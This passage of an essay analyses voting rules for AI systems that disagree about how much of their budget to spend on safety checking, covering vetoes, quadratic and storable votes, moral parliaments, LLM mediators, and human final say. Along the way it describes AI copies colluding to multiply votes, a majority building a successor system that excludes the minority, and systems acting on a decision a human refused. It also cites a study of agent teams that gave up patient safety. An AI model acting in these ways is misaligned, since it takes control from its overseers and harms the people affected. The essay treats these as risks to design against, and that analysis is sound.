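Any voting rule that protects E when it is outnumbered would also protect A when A is outnumbered. Whoever designs the rule therefore has to decide how much power to give minorities, since the power that could keep a minority with better values from losing could also let one with worse values win.

Suppose a designer thinks that minorities have the better values in a fraction p of disagreements. Protecting a minority does G of good when its values are better and L of harm when they are worse, so protection is worthwhile on average if pG > (1 − p)L. If p is 1/4, G must be more than three times L. That could be true of a decision to delete every saved copy of a system, which nobody can reverse, but is unlikely for next month's budget. If the protection is a veto, whether it is worthwhile also depends on the status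 quo, because a veto preserves bad policies as well as good ones.

### The cost of being overridden and the cost of agreeing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask how many votes a rational member would want a proposal to need. One of the two costs they add up is external costs, which are what a member expects to lose from decisions others take against its wishes. These costs fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because a member can then block anything that would harm it.

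The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises as the rule requires more members to agree. It rises slowly at first, since the others can replace a member who asks for too much. It rises steeply near unanimity, because nobody can be replaced and each member can hold out for most of the gain. The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs. The table uses invented costs for a group of five.

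| Votes needed | Cost of agreeing | Cost of being overridden (routine matter) | Total | Cost of being overridden (severe harm) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 80 | 81 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 60 | 63 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 40 | 47 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Here a simple majority is best for the routine matter, and unanimity is best for the severe harm. Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that a group should use different rules for different kinds of decisions. They expect people to insist on near-unanimity before a group may change anyone's basic rights or property, but to accept less agreement for ordinary public services.

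Critics reply that refusing to act can also do harm. The political scientist Douglas Rae attacks the ideal of unanimous consent in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*. When members of a group disagree about whether to change a policy or keep it, someone has to live with a result they did not accept. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* sets out the related charge that unanimity gives too much power to whoever likes things as they are. Buchanan and Tullock do count lost bargains as part of the burden of reaching agreement. But that burden is much greater for a member who suffers under the present policy than for one who benefits from it, so the two would choose different rules.

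A higher threshold can also hurt the minority it is meant to help. Suppose a group has two blocs of 40 members and one of 20. If a proposal needs 51 votes, any two blocs can pass it, and the small bloc can break up a coalition of the large ones by offering one of them better terms. If a proposal needs 75 votes, it passes only when both large blocs support it, and they don't need the small one. The small bloc's votes can't change the outcome, so it has no bargaining power.

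### Vetoes over named harms

A group can decide most things by majority and give each member a veto only over a short list of harms. Buchanan and Tullock mention a rule of this type in city planning. A city may require the consent of nearly all the neighbours before an owner can use land in a way the zoning plan forbids, though it needs no such consent for its other business.

In the checking example, the list might contain only a veto that any system can use against a cut that takes checking below 25 percent. Suppose the systems now spend 50 percent on checking and A makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal under majority rule. Without the veto, A gets 10 percent, because C would accept that. With the veto, A can get no less than 25 percent. If the systems instead spend 5 percent, A cannot use the veto to stop an increase. A general four-vote rule, by contrast, keeps every status quo in the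 gridlock interval, whether checking is too low or too high.

This veto helps E more than A because the people who wrote it had already decided that too little checking is the danger, and so built part of the outside standard into the rule. If they were wrong, and heavy checking wastes resources that could have cured diseases, the veto protects that waste. The list also omits harms that nobody foresaw and does nothing about harm from inaction.

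The clause is also hard to enforce. A could relabel routine record-keeping as checking and cut other checks, so someone has to rule on what counts. The rules must also prevent the majority from deleting the clause by an ordinary vote, which is how US Senate majorities ended the filibuster on nominations.

### Letting members spend votes where they care most

Under storable votes, members can save votes on some decisions and use them on others. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give an example with 55 people who want to pass three proposals and 45 who want to block all three. Each majority member values winning on the three proposals, in order, at 3, 2 and 1, and each minority member at 1, 2 and 3.

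If each person has one vote per proposal, the majority wins all three. Vote trading cannot help the minority, because the majority already gets everything and has no reason to trade. If each person instead has three votes to divide among the proposals, the minority can put all 135 of its votes on the third. If the majority casts one vote per person on each proposal, the minority wins the third by 135 to 55. The total value to all 100 people then rises from 330 to 410, because the minority cares much more about that proposal than the majority does.

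The majority could still win the third proposal, but doing so would take at least 136 of its 165 votes, leaving at most 29 for the two proposals it values more. It also does not know in advance where the minority will concentrate its votes. The minority therefore tends to win when it cares a lot and the majority cares little. Casella and her co-authors tested the system in laboratory experiments, and both the frequency of minority victories and the payoffs matched their theory. Participants did not always follow the theory's voting strategy, but they consistently cast more votes when they had more at stake.

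*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used people's stated strength of feeling to simulate elections in which each voter had one bonus vote. When the minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, total welfare had an 85 to 95 percent chance of rising. The effect was smaller and less reliable when both sides felt equally strongly.

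Quadratic voting also measures strength of feeling, but it charges members for expressing it. In *Quadratic voting*, Lalley and Weyl describe a system in which members buy votes with "voice credits", and v votes cost v² credits. One member who spends 25 credits gets five votes and defeats four opponents who each spend one credit and get one vote. If those four care enough to spend four credits each, they get eight votes for 16 credits and win. The same number of votes therefore takes fewer credits when more members share them, though a few members with intense preferences can still win.

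Charging v² credits for v votes makes votes proportional to how much a member cares. Suppose each vote is worth u credits to a member. The member will choose v to maximize uv − v², which gives v = u/2, so a member that cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If v votes cost only v credits, a member that valued a vote at more than one credit would spend everything it had.

Collusion is quadratic voting's best-known weakness. *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* gives the example of two friends with $100 each who care about different causes. Alone, each buys ten votes for their own cause. If both split their money evenly between the two causes, each cause gets about 14 votes for the same total spending. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates that three to seven people with extreme preferences might be enough to distort a referendum the size of California's if nobody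 else expected them to collude. He thinks the real number would be larger, nearly 100 in one of his examples, because each colluder would be tempted to let the others pay. He describes these calculations as approximations, not full proofs.

That temptation would be weak among copies of one AI system that share a goal. If E divided its 25 credits among 25 copies that counted as separate voters, they could buy 25 votes instead of five. Quadratic voting therefore needs a sound rule for how copies vote even more than ordinary voting does. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, also warns that a version with a fixed stock of points could make control of the agenda more important. For example, A could drain E's credits before the vote that mattered by proposing several times in a row to abolish checking.

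Like a veto, storable and quadratic votes are neutral between better and worse values. They give more influence to members who care more, and a system with a harmful obsession may care more than anyone. They help better values only if the members who hold those values also care more about the right issues. If E has the best judgement on every question but no question it cares about most, it gains little from either rule.

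### A lottery that gives the minority something to trade

Philosophers have designed another rule for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In the "moral parliament", an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that the delegates negotiate and then vote by "proportional chances". Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a minority with 20 percent of the delegates has a 20 percent chance of deciding. That risk gives the other delegates a reason to offer the minority a compromise.

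Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing dinner. Delegates with 40 percent of the seats care only about human welfare and want pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 percent care about pigs but not clams and favour linguine with clams, 10 percent care about all animals, and 20 percent forbid pork. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on lentil curry, which few rank first but none strongly object to.

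The same rule would change the checking budget. If talks failed, each system would have a one-in-five chance of getting its ideal point. The result would be an average of 48 points from E's ideal, so E would accept any guaranteed figure of 42 percent or more. The average distance for A would be 32 points, so A would accept anything up to 42 percent, and B, C and D would also accept 42. The group could therefore agree on 42 percent, compared with 30 under majority rule. Without E, the same reasoning gives 30, so including E raises the agreed figure by 12 points, even though E persuades no one and owns nothing.

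A real lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost everyone rejects. If one member in 100 wants something catastrophic and refuses every compromise, it has a 1 percent chance of winning each vote. Over 100 votes, the chance that it wins at least once is about 63 percent. Others will also concede more to a member whose plan frightens them, which rewards a system for holding terrible aims or pretending to hold them.

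Newberry and Ord avoid the risk of an unlucky draw by having imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. They acknowledge that real legislators would eventually notice this. AI systems that remembered earlier decisions would too, and the majority would then stop making concessions. Even while delegates believe the lottery is real, the method can produce a bad result, because they have little reason to unite behind one of several similar plans. If 80 delegates split evenly among five safe plans, each plan gets 16 votes, and a dangerous plan with 20 votes wins.

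A more serious objection is that a majority can turn itself into a permanent bloc. Suppose 60 of 100 delegates propose a successor system that represents only them and will make all later decisions. They have a 60 percent chance of winning the first lottery, and about a 99 percent chance of winning at least once if they can propose it five times. A minority of 20 trying the same thing would have about a 67 percent chance after five attempts. If the option with the most votes always wins, the majority succeeds on the first vote.

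Before anyone knows which proposals will come up, the delegates might all agree never to vote for lock-in, such as building a successor that excludes the minority. But a faction that expected to move first might refuse to sign. Lock-in is also hard to define without loopholes, because such a successor can look much like an ordinary technical upgrade. Three delegates who promised always to vote together would have nearly the same effect without building anything.

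### Compromises written by a language model

In all these rules, someone still has to find a good compromise. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, give that job to a language model. They have in mind communities that want to write a shared document, such as a constitution. Each member has an ideal text and begins as a coalition of one. A mediator then repeats these steps:

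1. It picks two coalitions whose texts are close together.
2. It writes a compromise, giving more weight to the larger coalition.
3. Members of both coalitions vote on whether to move to the new text. In the simplest version, they accept if it is closer to their ideal text than the status quo is.
4. It stops when one coalition contains a majority of all members.

A program measures how close two texts are by turning each into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning. In simulations with up to 1,000 agents, GPT-3.5 wrote the agents' ideal texts, sentences of at most 15 words about global warming. It also wrote ten candidate compromises at each step, and the program chose the one nearest to the weighted average. With the best prompt, the process took 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when the model wrote only one candidate and 41.8 when it wrote a random sentence. The simulations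 assume that agents prefer texts whose numbers are closer to those of their ideal text, and no people judged the sentences.

The procedure does not protect members outside the winning coalition. In an example with three agents, B and C agree on a compromise and the process stops before anyone consults A. The distances in that example imply that A prefers the result to the status quo, but the procedure does not ensure this.

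The outsiders can lose badly on the checking scale. Suppose the systems currently spend 50 percent. The mediator merges A and B at 15, then adds C at the weighted average of 20. All three prefer 20 to 50, so the process stops. The move from 50 to 20 increases D's distance from its ideal point from 10 to 40 points, and E's from 40 to 70. The mediator has found the majority that is easiest to win over, much as a proposer would in Baron and Ferejohn's model, even though it has no interest of its own.

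Briman and colleagues let the group require a supermajority or full consensus before the process stops, which would protect D and E but carry the usual risk of deadlock. They leave to future work methods for giving minorities proportional influence. They also assume that the mediator knows everyone's ideal text and that members do not misstate theirs to pull the compromise toward what they want.

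### Parliaments of AI delegates

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose implementing the moral parliament in software, as an "automated parliament". One AI delegate might represent utilitarianism, another deontology (an ethics of duties) and a third virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer to a moral question, and the other delegates revise it in turn. Every delegate scores every finished answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest weighted total wins.

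The proposal includes a safeguard against delegates settling for less than they could get, as language models tend to do. During training, a delegate earns a bonus for producing the winning answer only if that answer fits its own theory well enough. A delegate could still exaggerate by scoring every answer 0 except its favourite.

So far the evidence covers only the scoring. The researchers showed three chatbots 40 answers that people had scored, then tested them on 20 more. Together, these examples and the parliamentary set-up cut a measure of scoring error by 57 percent compared with a plain prompt. This was a small test of whether a model can grade an answer by a given theory. It does not show that delegates would find good compromises or defend a minority view under pressure.

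In this parliament the designer chooses both the delegates and their weights. A theory with a weight of 10 percent is represented because the designer included it. This solves the problem of copies, since running a delegate 1,000 times does not change its weight. But systems with values of their own would have to agree on the weights before adopting the method, and A and E would each want a larger weight.

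### Giving one member a job instead of a vote

A group can also protect a value by making one member responsible for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of Claude models. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data supplied, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

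A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, usually gave up more than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on the other.

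Several remedies that resemble ordinary deliberation were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review one another's work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and appointed one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Either measure alone helped only in some cases, and even the two together only partly closed the gap for one model on the news task.

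The agents' transcripts suggest why the lead helped. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm and try to fix it, partly because each kept to its own assignment. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task. The link was weaker in the news task. The specification seemed instead to work by making the agents' individual decisions more cautious.

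As safety lead in the budget example, E could correct a dangerous decision without a majority, even if four systems disagreed with it. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents that shared one goal and one model, so the lead had the same values as everyone else and only had to act on them. If A were the lead, it could use the same authority to remove checks. Assigning a role helps better values only when whoever assigns it can tell which member has them, or can watch the lead closely and replace it if necessary. A published specification makes this easier because others can compare the lead's actions with the specification.

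### Leaving the last word to a human

The AI systems could instead advise a human who makes the decision. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock point out that letting one person decide is the easiest way to avoid bargaining. The others then bear the full risk of being overridden, because that person may choose something that harms them. For a group of AI systems, letting a human decide helps if the human's values are closer to the outside standard than the majority's are, and hurts if they are further away. In either case, a minority with better values than both would still lose.

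How much the human controls depends on what the systems put forward. Suppose the human would like to spend 70 percent on checking and the systems now spend 5. If the five systems vote and submit only the winning figure, 30, the human can either accept it or stay at 5, and will accept it. If every system may submit its own figure, the human will choose D's 60. If the human may also amend the proposals, the result is 70. A minority's right to send its proposal directly to the human can therefore matter more than its vote.

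The arrangement also assumes that the human can understand the choices, has time to examine them and hears honest reasons. A person who has to approve thousands of decisions a day may end up accepting whatever the majority recommends. The guarantee that Collina and colleagues proved depends on similar assumptions. If the systems control the machines that carry out decisions, a human who refuses a proposal also needs a way to stop the systems from carrying it out anyway.
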